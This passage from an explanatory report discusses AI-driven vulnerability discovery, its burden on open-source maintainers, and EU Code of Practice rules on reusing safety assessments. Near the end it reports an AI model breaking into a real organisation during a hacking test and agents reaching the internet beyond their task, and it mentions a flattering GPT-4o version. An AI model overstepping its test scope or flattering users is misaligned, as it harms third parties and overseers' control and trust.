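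Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by early November. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who can't rely on the ratings have to read every report to find the urgent ones.

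Companies do much better at fixing their own software, which they pay people to maintain. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that businesses had used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of getting a patching tool. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

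The figures understate what defenders have done because they leave out the fixes that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. Nobody outside those companies can say how many fixes they made. The security expert Bruce Schneier commented on the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that defenders had patched so few flaws, and thought Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

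Other institutions have started to adapt. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. The US standards agency NIST decided to stop analysing every new entry in its national vulnerability database and to prioritise flaws that are in critical software or that attackers already exploit. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which should help if it pays maintainers to fix flaws.

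The backlog grew throughout those seven months, so extra people to check reports and write patches would have helped more than a longer head start. A developer planning another such programme could arrange for that work before starting to search.

### Rules for carrying lessons between models and companies

Developers could save time if they didn't have to relearn everything for each model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them reuse some earlier work. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a new model on the European market, but doesn't have to repeat any part of the model's earlier assessments that is still appropriate.

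Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. These evaluators should get access to materials including a model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But a developer can skip this step if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The comparison depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer must know the older model well to make this comparison, so the exemption is mostly useful for a company's own series.

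Under the rule, then, a lesson from one model legally carries over to the next if the two are similar enough. This is reasonable for a small update, and a big advance in ability should fail the similarity test. But small updates can go wrong too. A comparison of benchmark scores could easily have classed the flattering version of GPT-4o as similarly safe to the one before it.

No developer appears to have announced that it used the exemption. The public would also struggle to find out, because the developer of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" is also exempt from publishing a summary of its safety framework and model report, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Outsiders would therefore get less evidence about a model judged safe because it resembles another. It would be better to require developers to publish the comparison.

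The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure, and to keep those reports for at least five years. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to do it. Signatories must also keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because they might otherwise lose it. OpenAI could diagnose its agents' behaviour from May onwards only because it still had the records.

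These reports go to the European AI Office, so another developer benefits only if the office passes the lesson on, which it may not be able to do quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter complained in 2025 that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier developments, and asked for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Apart from emergency updates in rare cases, they suggested revising the chapter about every two years, a period in which the leading AI developer would change about 15 times at the recent pace.

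The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods directly, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI later adapted to test whether its models stay within their task. Each company can now build on that test without repeating the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers share news of their failures more slowly. Anthropic may not have known in April 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real organisation during a test, and it disclosed the break-in at the end of July. If it had found the problem and told other developers within a month, OpenAI would have had a good reason to check its own hacking tests in May, when its agents were just beginning to reach the internet.
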